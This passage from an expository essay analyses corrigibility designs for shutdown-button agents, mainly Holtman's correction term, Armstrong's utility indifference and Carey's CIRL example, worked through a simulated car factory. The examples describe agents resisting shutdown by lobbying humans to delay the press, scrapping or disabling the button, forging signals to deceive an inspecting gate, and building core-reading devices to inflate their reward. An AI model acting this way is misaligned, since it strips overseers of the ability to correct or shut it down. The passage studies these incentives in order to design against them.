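Under C3, the world may react to what the agent does, but not to what is in its core. People can still react as strongly as they like to the button press, which is part of x. Their beliefs about the machine are also part of x, so these stay the same in the exchange, and the base agent is among people who think its button works. C3 fails if anyone or anything reads the core directly. Suppose a supplier inspects the factory's software each month and delivers parts only to machines with a shutdown function. The base agent would get no parts, so it might stockpile them before the inspection. The modified agent would still get its parts and would have no reason to copy it. When C3 fails, the agent can also have an incentive to build a device that reads its own core.

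The equality in D5 is about one action at a time, but C1 and C3 extend it to whole histories. If both agents start in the same x before anyone presses the button, they take the same action, the world responds with the same probabilities, and both cores survive, so the agents face the same range of next states. This repeats until someone presses the button, so until then nobody watching the factory could tell which agent was running it.

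Everitt and colleagues used a condition much like C2 and C3 in 2016. They assumed that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on how it has modified itself. They called the assumption about beliefs mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly secure. The assumption about utility also served to show that an agent can be safe without a penalty for self-modification. A penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's computations without changing its behaviour.

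Holtman does not claim his three conditions are the weakest possible. He thinks C2 and C3 come mostly from his notation, but some version of C1 seems unavoidable. That is plausible, since the definition cannot constrain an agent that has lost the function the definition is about.

### Which base agent to copy

A natural objection is that an agent with an ordinary goal resists being corrected, so an agent that copies it faithfully should resist too.

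The answer depends on what the button does to the base agent. In D5, the base agent has R_N in its core, and R_N counts cars regardless of the button. Pressing the button doesn't change the core, so the agent goes on building petrol cars. Its future is worth 200 whether or not a press is coming. Lobbying would lose it 2 and gain it nothing, so it doesn't lobby, and neither does an agent that copies it.

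Now suppose instead that pressing the button writes R_S into the core, whatever was there before. This base agent faces the same choice as the modified agent with no correction term: one step before the press is due, lobbying is worth 117 and building petrol cars is worth 110. It therefore lobbies, and a faithful copy would too, so the objection is right about this base agent.

Both base agents maximise R_N, so the instruction to "behave like the base agent" is incomplete until the designer says what a button press would do to that agent. Holtman's base agent doesn't resist the button, but only because pressing it has no effect. That is enough, because nobody has to build or run this agent. It serves only as a standard for the modified agent's actions, and a designer would want that standard to be an agent that does its job and has no incentive to influence the button.

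The choice does not guarantee good behaviour, because R_N can give the base agent other reasons to care about the button. Holtman tested this by letting his agent press or disable the button in one time step, with a side effect on production in that step. If production fell by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. If production was unchanged, it was indifferent, and if production rose by 1 per cent, it either pressed the button or disabled it. D5 permits this, because the base agent would have done the same for the extra cars. Similarly, if suppliers cut their deliveries after a press, even an agent with R_N in its core loses production, and so has a reason to lobby. Holtman assumes that R_N contains no incentive of this kind. He recommends designing the button so that tampering with it loses more cars than it gains.

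A designer can also change the base agent on purpose. In the design for which Holtman proves his main result, the agent on the right-hand side of D5 maximises R_N plus an extra term g. If g is zero, this is the plain R_N agent. In his simulations, g is a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with R_S in its core would be unable to earn at least 5 from the current state. It makes the agent look after equipment that it will need only after the press. In one test, the electric-car line was going to break down unless the agent gave up one car early on, and the agent did so only when g was included. An agent with g therefore imitates a slightly more prudent base agent than the original, which Holtman treats as a permitted exception to the fifth requirement.

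The base agent can be confused with the "baseline agent" in Holtman's second 2020 paper, which is the modified agent without its correction term. The baseline agent lobbies, and Holtman uses it to show what the correction term prevents, so imitating it would defeat the purpose of the correction.

### The case for comparing actions

D5 is attractive mainly because it is easy to interpret. An agent that maximises R_N and ignores the button is about the simplest agent possible, and designers can study it in a simulator before they add any shutdown mechanism. If D5 holds, whatever they learn about its choices in a given state also applies to the modified agent in that state until someone presses the button. This includes its faults, so a dangerous loophole in R_N stays dangerous until someone finds it and presses the button, and Holtman warns that people may not survive finding it.

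D5 is also more precise than the usual verbal descriptions, because it concerns only the agent's choices and doesn't require us to decide what the agent believes. Holtman calls it "not completely accurate" to say that the agent acts as if it believed nobody will ever press the button. In the car factory, the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the button will be pressed, and in some corner cases that prediction affects what the agent does.

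Comparing actions is stricter than comparing results, because two agents can be equally effective while doing quite different things. *Corrigibility Transformation* compares results, requiring that the agent pursue its goal as effectively as before when nobody requests an update. D5 compares actions, so a single state before the press in which the actions differ is enough to refute it.

The definition assumes that an agent has a reward function that one can take out and replace. A commenter on *New paper* objects that developers who train a model can't choose its goal nearly this precisely. Holtman replies that there should be a way to add the same safety layer to a trained model, but is unsure whether or how this could be done for a neural network. For such a system, D5 defines what success would be if its goal could be isolated, but doesn't provide a way to isolate it.

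Holtman also gives a version of the comparison that does not exchange the core. Both agents have R in their cores, but one treats it as an instruction to maximise R_N. Nothing that reads the core can tell the agents apart, so the equality no longer needs C2 or C3, only a condition like C1. He concedes that this version is harder to interpret, because the agent to be copied now stores one reward function and acts on another.

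## How is an agent built that provably acts like its base agent?

The modified agent with no correction term lobbies because a press lowers the value of its future, in the endless factory from 200 to 100. If the agent received the missing 100 as reward at the moment of the press, it would gain nothing from lobbying. Armstrong's and Holtman's designs all rely on a compensating reward of this kind. It is only a number in the agent's reward function, so it doesn't change the factory's output. Choosing the number is the hard part, because the right amount depends on what the agent has done so far and what it could still do.

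### The first compensation payments

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines people who guard an AI with explosives because they don't fully understand its goal. A capable AI that wanted to defect would first take control of the detonator, or of the person holding it. But if it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do so.

Armstrong gets this result by making the explosion depend on a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, where X = 1 sets off the explosives. He groups together all possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the average where X = 0. The new utility v is

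v = u if X = 0,

v = u − U₁ + U₀ if X = 1.

Both halves of the group now have the average U₀. If the AI expects 200 from surviving and 0 from an explosion, v adds 200 to every world with an explosion. If its prospects improve to 1,000, v adds 1,000 instead, so the AI stays indifferent even after a lottery win, which it would not with a fixed reward for shutting down. The designers need access to u but don't have to understand it. However, people could hardly sort all possible worlds into groups, so the AI would have to do it, which Armstrong considers potentially dangerous.

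Armstrong wanted physics to fix the probability of the chance event, partly because the calculation divides zero by zero if the AI discovers that X = 0 is impossible. Soares and colleagues later tied their correction term to the people's decision to press the button, so their agent could improve its score by building an arm that pressed the button after a lost coin toss. Under Armstrong's 2010 rule the arm doesn't help, because the correction term after a lost toss is an average over worlds in which the toss was also lost. By our calculation, the toss is worth 5 with or without the arm.

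With the payment, the agent's beliefs stay accurate, but it behaves as if the shutdown signal could never get through. If the designers made the adjustment in the other direction, changing the worlds where the signal is blocked to match those where it gets through, the agent would behave as if shutdown always worked. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives two reasons against instead making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. "Nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and giving a superintelligence a false belief could have unpredictable effects.

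The 2015 paper also extends the compensating reward from shutdown to a change of goal. Armstrong first considers an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and can ask. Suppose it gives equal weight to baking cakes and to causing deaths, can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking is worth 1, because the agent will then bake one cake. Not asking is worth 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This motive would disappear if, given any fact, no action could shift the agent's expected verdict on which utility function is right. Armstrong states this condition but did not know how to build an agent that meets it, so he returned to compensating rewards.

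Suppose the agent has the utility function u and people send a signal telling it to adopt v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E[v | signal passes] + E[u | signal blocked],

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. On average the first two terms cancel, so the agent can expect what it would have had under u. Armstrong proves that it acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

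One of his lemmas shows that the agent acts like a permanent u-maximiser even when it knows its goal will change to v. Suppose it can raise u by 5 now or by 6 later, but not both, and the change will come before the later opportunity. It waits, as a permanent u-maximiser would, and so never gets the 6.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour a seamless transition. In their example, a robot gives out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half of those attending are adults, and each person's appearance correctly shows whether they are an adult with probability 2/3. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification, and another 1 if a human, who checks one person in a hundred, finds a wristband mistake. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximises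 the sum of these rewards gives everyone a wristband, which is worth 0.99 per person, whereas giving them only to people who look adult is worth about 0.50.

To prevent this, the robot switches from the wristband reward R to the drinks reward R′ after the first stage, and receives a corrective reward at the switch:

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most the robot could have expected from then on under R, and V(R′) is what it expects under R′. Before the switch, the expected total is V(R′) + V*(R) − V(R′) = V*(R). The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and later serves everyone who has one.

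The proof assumes that the switch comes at a fixed time, but in the car factory, people decide when to press the button, and the agent can influence them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the corrective reward is not stable, because the agent would expect to gain or lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), which would make the corrective reward more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

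### Where to measure the loss

Compensation for the loss caused by a button press has to start from some point in time. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses a small game between a human and an AI that learns what the human values to show that the choice of this point matters.

The AI can choose an option worth 1 or a riskier one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one AI out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. If θ is 1, the faulty AI calculates that the risky option is worth 54, chooses it and causes a loss of 50. This happens in 5 per cent of games, which makes an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human can't make up for it in the other games, because no outcome is worth more than 2. With a shutdown command that always works, the human can order the safe option and then a shutdown, which yields 1 from a sound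 AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

Carey then lets the AI avoid the state in which people can shut it down, and compensates it for shutdown. In his first version, the compensation equals the reward the AI would expect from the moment it reaches that state. If avoiding the state slightly lowers the AI's reward, the AI doesn't avoid it, and the human can again expect 0.9. If avoiding it slightly raises the reward, perhaps because the AI can reuse the parts of the shutdown button, the faulty AI avoids it, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

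In the second version, the compensation equals what the AI could have gained by avoiding shutdown. This makes the AI exactly indifferent, so its choice is often undefined. A designer could tell it to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, and would defer so often that giving it autonomy would have little point. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

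The same choice arises in the car factory. Suppose the agent can scrap the button for parts worth 2. Scrapping it then gives a future worth 202, and leaving it alone gives one worth 200. Compensation measured at the press covers the 100 lost but not the 2 for the parts, so the agent scraps the button, as the base agent would. Compensation measured against scrapping makes both options worth 202, so the agent has no preference. A designer who wants exact imitation must therefore measure the loss at the press, and ensure by other means that the agent never gains by tampering with the button.

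### Holtman's correction term

Holtman measures both parts of the payment in the state x in which someone has just pressed the button. If we leave out his optional term g, the correction is

f = V(R_N, R_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

The first value is the future R_N reward that a base agent would get if it took over the factory at that moment. The second is the future R_S reward that an agent with only R_S would get in the same factory. The modified agent calculates both values with its own model of the world and adds the difference to its reward for the first step after the press.

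In the endless factory, f = 200 − 100 = 100. After the press, the agent builds electric cars worth 100 and has the payment of 100 as well, so its future is worth 200, the same as if there had been no press. One step before the press is due, its options are therefore

building ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 · 200 = 200,

lobbying for a later press: 18 + 0.9 · 200 = 198.

Without the correction these were worth 110 and 117. Lobbying for an earlier press also uses up one petrol car and comes to 198, so with the correction, lobbying only loses the agent 2.

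Both parts of the correction are necessary. Without the second part, the payment would be 200 and the future after a press would be worth 300. Suppose the press is due in two steps. Building petrol cars in both steps would be worth 20 + 18 + 0.81 · 300 = 281, but lobbying to bring the press forward by one step would be worth 18 + 0.9 · 300 = 288, so the agent would lobby. Without the first part, the payment would be −100 and the future after a press would be worth nothing, so the agent would resist harder than with no correction.

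The designers also no longer have to scale R_S correctly in advance. If each electric car earned 2.5 after the press, an agent with no correction would seek the press, because its future would then be worth 250. The correction of 200 − 250 = −50 brings the total back to 200. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate this balance itself when someone presses the button. If people had to choose the balance at that moment, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it.

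### The proof

The proof works backwards from the button press. It assumes Holtman's three conditions, which are roughly that the reward function in the agent's core survives, and that neither the rewards nor the rest of the world depend on whether the core contains R, R_N or R_S. It also uses his fixed tie-breaking rule.

*After the press.* In any state where someone pressed the button earlier, R is the same as R_S. This holds in all later states too, because the button stays pressed. We can write out the modified agent's calculation as one long formula of probabilities and rewards, and replace R with R_S throughout without changing its value. The result is the calculation of an agent with only R_S. The two agents therefore choose the same action, and

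V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x).

*At the press.* In the state where someone has just pressed the button, the modified agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_y p(Rx, a, Ry) · [R_S + f + γ · V(R_S, R_S y)].

The correction f depends on x but not on a or y. It adds the same amount to every action, so it can't change which is best, and the agent again acts as an agent with only R_S would. But f does affect how much the state is worth:

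V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + f = V(R_N, R_N x).

The two R_S terms cancel, so a state in which someone has just pressed the button has the same value for the modified agent as for the base agent.

For states before the press, we write out the modified agent's calculation, but stop each branch at the first state in which someone has just pressed the button. Every reward before that point is R_N. Each of these branches ends with the value of a pressed state, which we can replace with the base agent's value by the previous step. Branches that never reach a press contain only R_N. The formula is now the one the base agent would use, so both agents choose the same action, as D5 requires.

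When the press is two steps away, both agents calculate the value of building petrol cars as 20 + 0.9 · (20 + 0.9 · 200) = 200. The 200 inside the brackets is the payment the modified agent will receive, or, for the base agent, the value of continuing to build petrol cars.

The proof doesn't depend on how likely a press is, so it holds even when the press is certain. It also covers the bet that the agent of Soares and colleagues had an incentive to take. If the bet is lost and an arm presses the button, the correction starts from the factory's state after the loss, so it doesn't make up for the lost cars.

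In an appendix, Holtman adapts the correction to the version of the comparison that leaves R in both cores, and the same steps prove that version.

The correction also gives the agent a reason to protect R_S before anyone presses the button. Suppose the agent could rewrite that part of its core so that it would keep building petrol cars after the press. It judges the change by its present R, which scores petrol cars after the press with the original R_S. That future is worth −200, and the correction of 100 raises it to −100. One step before the press, the rewrite is therefore worth 20 + 0.9 · (−100) = −70. Leaving R_S alone is worth 200, so the agent would give up as much as 270 to avoid the rewrite.

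Holtman proves the general result for any change to R_S that would alter the agent's behaviour, provided that a press is possible and the changed agent would also be corrigible. In his simulation, the agent could change the reward for a petrol car after the press from its normal value of −2. It was indifferent to raising it to 0.5, which is still less than the 1 it gets for an electric car, but refused to raise it to 1 or more.

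### The simulated factory

Holtman used a simulator to help develop the correction term. The simulator runs the factory for 25 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and people press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies. The agent predicts its world perfectly and computes the best plan without learning. "Lobbying power" is the number of steps by which one act of lobbying moves the button press. Holtman uses it to represent the agent's intelligence, the gaps in any rules against lobbying, and people's ability to resist.

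| Lobbying power | Agent with no correction term | Agent with Holtman's term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never lobbies; press after step 6 | never lobbies; press after step 6 |
| 0.2 | lobbies once; press after step 7 | never lobbies; press after step 6 |
| 1 | lobbies from step 6 on; press only as the run ends | never lobbies; press after step 6 |
| 2 | lobbies every second step from step 6 on; no press | never lobbies; press after step 6 |
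| 5 | lobbies every fifth step from step 6 on; no press | never lobbies; press after step 6 |

The agent with no correction lobbied at every power above zero that Holtman shows, from 0.1 to 5. The corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other nineteen, whatever its power. (The result for zero power with a correction comes from the later design described below, which behaved in the same way.)

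The simulation adds little evidence beyond the proof that the design works, because it applies the same definitions to one small world. It is more useful as a check on those definitions. Holtman also programmed the correction of Soares and colleagues and saw the failures they had predicted, which made him more confident that his simulator could reveal a bad design. None of this tests whether a trained system could contain such a reward function.

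### Goals that change more than once

The button allows a single change, from R_N to R_S, and the designers have to write R_S before they start the agent. Holtman's 2020 design removes both limits by letting people upload a new reward function whenever they like.

Holtman splits the reward function into two parts. The outer part, which he calls the container, is meant to stay the same for the agent's whole life. It reads the inner part, the payload, which people can replace through an input terminal. They could use the terminal to correct a mistake, give the agent a different job or switch it off. Holtman imagines that the terminal could also accept spoken instructions such as "Fetch me some coffee".

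A container that passed on the payload's scores unchanged would give the agent a strong motive to manipulate people into uploading a function that gave enormous rewards for every step. Holtman uses a balancing term to prevent this and, like Soares and colleagues, does not rely on penalties.

Let i be the payload now in force and h the one in force a step earlier. V_i(s) is the value of state s to an agent that has only i and keeps it forever. The container's reward for going from s to s′ is

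i(s, s′) + V_h(s) − V_i(s).

If nobody has uploaded anything new, i and h are the same and the last two terms cancel. If someone has, the balancing term compensates for the difference between the old prospects and the new ones.

In the factory, replacing R_N with R_S triggers a payment of 200 − 100 = 100, as before. Suppose people later change their minds and upload R_N again. The agent could expect 100 under R_S and would expect 200 under R_N, so the payment is 100 − 200 = −100 and its total is still 100. A return to petrol cars is a disaster under R_S, but the agent has no reason to prevent it. Holtman points out that this makes the agent safer but doesn't necessarily make the world safer, since people may be wrong to go back to petrol.

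The payment also removes the agent's motive to obtain a more generous payload. If people replaced R_N with a function that gave a thousand times as much for each car, the future would be worth 200,000 and the payment would be −199,800. The values must be finite, because an infinite reward would make the payment meaningless. Armstrong attached a similar condition to his payment in 2015.

Holtman replaces D5 and its companions with a single statement, S1: in every state, the agent acts as would an agent that had only the current payload. His proof assumes only that the terminal correctly reports which payload was in force one step earlier.

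We can check the result with a shorter argument. Suppose that a state s is worth V_h(s) to the agent with the container, where h is the previous payload. At the next step, the current payload i will be the previous one, so the next state s′ will be worth V_i(s′). The balancing term does not depend on the agent's action. The agent therefore chooses the action that maximises the expected value of

i(s, s′) + γ · V_i(s′),

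which is what an agent with only i would maximise. The best action is worth V_i(s), and adding the balancing term V_h(s) − V_i(s) gives V_h(s), as we supposed. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the value formula has only one solution, so this must be it.

S1 covers any number of uploads because each payment refers only to the payload before it.

### Does the model need so many steps?

Holtman's proofs are hard to read because every value is defined in terms of later values. johnswentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a different design. A commenter there argued that Holtman's model was worse than the one used by Soares and colleagues, because its many time steps make every proof go through recursive definitions without adding any important mechanism, and make mistakes easier to miss. The commenter had spent tens of minutes following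 definitions before seeing that the agent acts as a permanent R_N-maximiser before the button press and a permanent R_S-maximiser afterwards. One could define the agent so that this was obvious, perhaps in a model with only two steps.

The complaint about presentation is fair, because the main idea can be explained with three cases and a few numbers, without recursion.

But some problems only show up over many steps. In the two-step model, people have one chance to press the button, so lobbying can change whether they press it but not when. Holtman therefore needed more steps to discover the unintended bonus of 36 that led one corrected agent to lobby for an earlier press. He also had to choose how to extend the two-step formula to a longer history because, as he notes, its "first action" could mean the last action before the press or everything the agent has done up to then.

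Holtman's main argument for his model is that it puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent can lose it or change it. This matters for the commenter's suggestion. Suppose we define an agent directly by two rules. Before the press, it chooses as a permanent R_N-maximiser would, and after the press, it chooses as a permanent R_S-maximiser would. This agent imitates the base agent just as well as Holtman's does. But before the press, it plans as if it will always maximise R_N, so it expects no loss from deleting the second rule, whereas Holtman's agent expects to lose the 270 calculated above. A model in which nothing can alter the agent's goal could not show this difference, though one with fewer steps might.

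The commenter also objected that the model lets the agent observe everything at every step. Holtman acknowledges that a realistic agent would see only part of the world. The agent in his simulator calculates its correction by perfectly predicting two futures, at least one of which will never happen.

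## When do imitation and maximisation demand different actions?

Holtman's proof that the modified agent copies its base agent relies on condition C3, which requires that nothing else in the world can read the core's contents. Under C3, an agent that imitates the base agent also does what is best according to R_N, so imitation and maximisation require the same actions. If something else can read the core, they can require different actions, and the correction term may no longer keep the agent indifferent to the button.

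This comparison requires the unchanged-goal sense of maximising, in which the agent assumes that it will always choose its actions by R_N. An agent that maximises in the real-future sense lobbies even in the ordinary car factory. The base agent never lobbies, so maximising in this sense already conflicts with imitation there.

### Worlds that cannot read the core

In an ordinary decision process, which keeps the reward function outside the world, the base agent in state x chooses the action that maximises

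Σ_y p(x, a, y) · [R_N(x, y) + γ · V_N(y)],

where V_N(y) is the value of y to an agent that pursues R_N forever. Now suppose we want to know which action is best by R_N for the modified agent. We put that agent in x and add up the same rewards with the same probabilities, because nothing in the formula depends on which agent is acting. The two sums are identical, so with a fixed rule for ties they pick out the same action.

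This justifies Holtman's step from imitation to maximisation in his second 2020 paper. His agent acts as an agent with only the current payload would (S1), and he infers that it fully optimises utility as measured by that payload. The inference is valid in his model because the outer reward function, the container, lies outside the world.

The payload appears in the state as a signal from the input terminal, so other machines could react to it. But S1 compares two agents in the same state, with the same signal, so any machine that reads the signal responds the same way to both. The proof of S1 therefore doesn't need a condition on what the rest of the world can read. Holtman adds such a condition only for a second property, that the agent is indifferent to who controls the terminal.

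When the core is part of the world, conditions C1 to C3 are needed to make the two sums equal again. They ensure that the core survives and that replacing R with R_N in it changes no reward or probability.

### A gate that reads the core

Here is an example of our own in which C3 fails. The agent is a mobile machine, and nobody will press its button. A gate near the factory leads to a better production line, which would double the agent's reward from 20 to 40 a step. The gate's lock reads the agent's core and opens only if the core holds R_N. Walking to the gate takes one step, in which the agent builds nothing. If the gate stays shut, the agent can go back to building cars at the old rate.

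| Action | Value if the core holds R_N | Value if the core holds R |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and build petrol cars | 200 | 200 |
| Walk to the gate | 0.9 · 400 = 360 | at most 0.9 · 200 = 180 |

The base agent walks, so D5, the formal statement of the imitation reading, requires the modified agent to walk too. It walks to a gate that will not open and gets at most 180. Under the maximising reading, the modified agent stays where it is and gets 200.

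The imitator gets 180 only if the lock checks the core once and then jams. If the lock checks again at every attempt, the imitator does much worse. D5 covers every state before a press, including the one in which the agent stands in front of the shut gate. A base agent in that state would try the gate, because the gate would open for it. The modified agent must therefore try it too, at this step and every later one, so it never builds another car.

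The main practical argument for D5 is that designers can study the base agent in a simulator and then know what the modified agent will do. The gate undermines this argument because designers would still know the modified agent's actions, but not the results. The simulator would show a factory with twice the output, while the real machine would stand at the gate and produce nothing. This favours the maximising reading.

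A different consideration seems to favour imitation. Suppose the agent can spend one step making a false signal that the lock reads as R_N. For the modified agent, making the signal and then walking to the gate is worth 0.81 · 400 = 324, which is more than the 200 from staying. Under the maximising reading, it should therefore hide what is in its core. The gate opens for the base agent without a false signal, so the base agent doesn't make one, and neither does an imitator.

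But this depends on which core the gate admits. If it opens only to machines with a working shutdown function, the base agent has a reason to cheat. An imitator must then forge evidence of a shutdown function that it really has, and gets 324. A maximiser enters without forging anything and gets 360. People who inspect machines are more likely to demand a shutdown function than to forbid one, so in practice the risk of deception probably also favours the maximising reading.

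At the original gate, Holtman's own agent would stay in the factory. With no press coming, it scores everything by R_N and correctly predicts that the gate will stay shut. This violates D5 but doesn't contradict Holtman's theorem, which assumes C3.

### Sabotage that never happens

A possible press makes the failure of C3 more dangerous. The original correction term is

f = V(R_N, R_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

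The agent calculates the payment by considering two futures that will not happen, one in which the core holds R_N and one in which it holds R_S. The core actually holds R throughout. Anything that reacts to the difference can change the payment without changing what happens in the factory.

Holtman came across this while trying to prove D5. He could find no proof without a condition like C3, so he asked whether an agent could make C3 false. An agent could do this by building a detector that reads the core and connecting it to a machine that acts on the reading. He then found that his own corrigible agent would gain from building such a device.

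If the device detects R_S in the core, it slows or stops the production of electric cars. It never actually does this, because the modified agent's core holds R even after the press. But the correction subtracts the value of the factory to an agent whose core holds R_S, and in that imagined future the device does cut production. This lowers the subtracted value and so raises the correction. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

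Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the device lowers the subtracted value from 100 to 40. When someone presses the button, the agent can still expect 100 from building electric cars. Its future is now worth

100 + 200 − 40 = 260,

whereas a future without a press is worth 200. The agent has given itself a bonus of 60 for being corrected. If building the device costs one step of production, worth 20, it pays whenever the press is at most ten steps away, since 60 · 0.9^10 is about 21.

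The agent now also has a reason to make the press happen sooner. Suppose the press is due in two steps. Building petrol cars in both steps is worth 20 + 18 + 0.81 · 260 = 248.6. Lobbying for a press one step earlier is worth 18 + 0.9 · 260 = 252. By the same calculation, lobbying once is worth more than not lobbying whenever the press is two to eleven steps away.

Holtman's penalty g, which protects equipment needed after the press, doesn't prevent this, because an agent with R_S could still earn 40 and the penalty starts only below 5.

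Holtman added the device to his simulated factory, where people normally press the button after the sixth step. At every level of lobbying power he shows, the agent built the device in the third step and lobbied for an earlier press.

| Lobbying power | Actions before the press | Press after step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | petrol, petrol, device, lobby, lobby | 5 |
| 0.7 | lobby, lobby, device, lobby | 4 |
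| 0.8 | lobby, lobby, device, lobby | 4 |
| 1.0 | petrol, lobby, device, lobby | 4 |
| 1.5 | lobby, lobby, device | 3 |

At most of these levels the agent starts lobbying before it has built the device, because it already knows it will build it. The same design never lobbied without the device.

The fault lies in the method used to satisfy D5, which calculates a payment by exchanging cores, and not in the imitation reading as a requirement. The base agent's core never holds R_S, and the base agent has no correction term, so it would gain nothing from the device and wouldn't pay for it. D5 therefore forbids both the device and the lobbying.

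The gate from our own example distorts the other half of the same payment, which is the value to a base agent in the same position. If someone presses the button while the agent is in the factory, this value is 360, because a base agent there could walk through the gate. The modified agent's future after the press is then worth 100 + 360 − 100 = 360, compared with 200 if nobody presses, so it has a reason to seek the press even though it has built nothing. Among devices that react to R_N, Holtman considers only ones that do damage, and he points out that the agent has no motive to build them because they lower the payment. Something that helps an agent with R_N, such as the gate, raises the payment.

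### Hiding the core

One response is to make C3 true by stopping anything outside the core from reading it. This is more feasible than it sounds for the self-sabotage device, because after the press, an agent with R and an agent with R_S take the same actions, so a detector can't distinguish them by watching the factory. It has to measure either how the core physically stores its reward function or the calculations the core does with it.

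Holtman therefore proposes shielding the core and surrounding the shield with generators of electromagnetic, acoustic and gravitational noise. The reward function would also penalise the agent for entering a safety zone around this equipment. Unless someone discovers new physics, a detector outside the zone could then pick up almost no information, and the two values would differ only slightly from their undisturbed levels. Building any real detector would lose the agent more utility than that, so it would have no reason to build one.

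Shielding has a weakness when the agent's knowledge is imperfect. The agent may have a mistaken theory of physics which implies that some detector can work despite the noise. Because the agent calculates its payment with this theory, it would build the detector and start lobbying as if the shield weren't there, even though the detector would fail in reality.

Holtman himself finds shielding unsatisfying because it seems odd to use real noise generators to prevent sabotage that takes place only in an imagined future. He prefers to change what the agent imagines.

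### Keeping the same core in every calculation

Holtman repairs this by leaving R in the core and changing how the imagined agents use it. He defines two transformed agents, TN and TS. TN treats R as an instruction to maximise R_N, and TS treats it as an instruction to maximise R_S. If either agent finds another function in its core, it maximises that function.

Formally, let TN(r) be R_N if r is R, and r itself otherwise. In a world state rx, the TN agent takes the action a that maximises

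Σ_sy p(rx, a, sy) · [TN(r)(rx, sy) + γ · V_TN(TN(r), sy)].

V_TN scores the future using the function given as its first argument, on the assumption that a TN agent will choose all later actions. The probability p still depends on r, so the world reacts to the core as it really is, and only the agent's use of the core has changed. The TS agent is defined the same way, with R_S in place of R_N.

The improved correction term is

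f_T = V_TN(R_N, Rx) − V_TS(R_S, Rx).

Both values are now for agents with R in their cores, like the real agent. The self-sabotage device finds R and stays idle in both imagined futures, so building it no longer raises the payment. The gate stays shut in both, so its better production line no longer counts either. The table gives the modified agent's value at the press in the three versions of the factory, using the numbers above.

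| Factory | With the original correction | With the improved correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads the core | 100 + 200 − 100 = 200 | 100 + 200 − 100 = 200 |
| Self-sabotage device | 100 + 200 − 40 = 260 | 100 + 200 − 100 = 200 |
| Gate that opens to R_N | 100 + 360 − 100 = 360 | 100 + 200 − 100 = 200 |

In all three factories, the modified agent values a future without a press at 200. The improved correction therefore gives it no reason to seek or prevent a press, whether or not anything reads the core.

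Holtman can now state a new version of the fifth requirement, DD5:

π(Rx) = π_TN(Rx) for every x in which nobody has pressed the button.

The left side is the action of the modified agent. The right side is the action of an agent with the same core, in the same world, that uses the core to maximise R_N. The equation expresses the maximising reading, in which the modified agent does what is best by R_N for a machine that holds R. At the gate, this means staying in the factory, as we found before.

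DD5 doesn't require the modified agent to predict its own future accurately. The TN agent expects to keep choosing by R_N after a press, but the modified agent won't. The calculation is therefore right about the core and wrong about the later actions. Both are necessary, because an error about the core would send the agent to the gate, and a correct prediction of the later actions would make it lobby.

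| Standard for the agent's action | Core in the calculation | Later actions chosen by | At the gate | One step before a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (D5) | R_N | R_N | walks | builds petrol cars |
| Maximising, unchanged-goal sense (DD5) | R | R_N | stays | builds petrol cars |
| Maximising, real-future sense | R | R | stays | lobbies |

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) later turned this separation between the real world and the world used for planning into a general method. An agent using this method finds the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then takes that action in the real one.

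### What each version costs

The proof of D5 needs conditions C1, C2 and C3, while the proof of DD5 needs only CC1. CC1 requires that, when the core holds R, the modified agent, the TN agent and the TS agent all choose actions that are certain to leave the core unchanged.

The proof follows the same steps as the old one, but R stays in the core throughout, so Holtman no longer needs C2 and C3 to justify exchanging cores. At the press, the two TS values cancel, leaving

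V(R, Rx) = V_TN(R_N, Rx).

Before the press, the agent's calculation therefore contains only R_N rewards and TN values, and DD5 follows.

Holtman says that the improved agent has a smaller attack surface, in the computer-security sense. An attacker who can read the core, or persuade the agent to build something that reads it, gains no control over the correction. This is the strongest argument for the maximising reading, because the agent's own incentives can make C3 fail. A designer who relies on C3 has to defend it against the agent for as long as the agent runs.

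The drawback is that DD5 is harder to interpret. The TN agent stores a reward function with three cases and a correction term but acts on only one of the cases, and few people would call that the base agent. The imitation reading is better for explaining what the finished machine will do.

If nothing in the world reacts to the core and the core survives, the base agent and the TN agent take the same actions, so an agent that satisfies DD5 also satisfies D5. A designer can therefore build the agent with the improved correction and describe it as a copy of the base agent in ordinary conditions. If something does learn to read the core, that description would no longer be accurate, but the designer can expect DD5 to hold, and the agent would still have no reason to influence the button.

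### When the core can be lost

Neither proof covers an agent that might lose or replace its reward function, because D5 depends on C1, DD5 depends on CC1, and both conditions require certainty.

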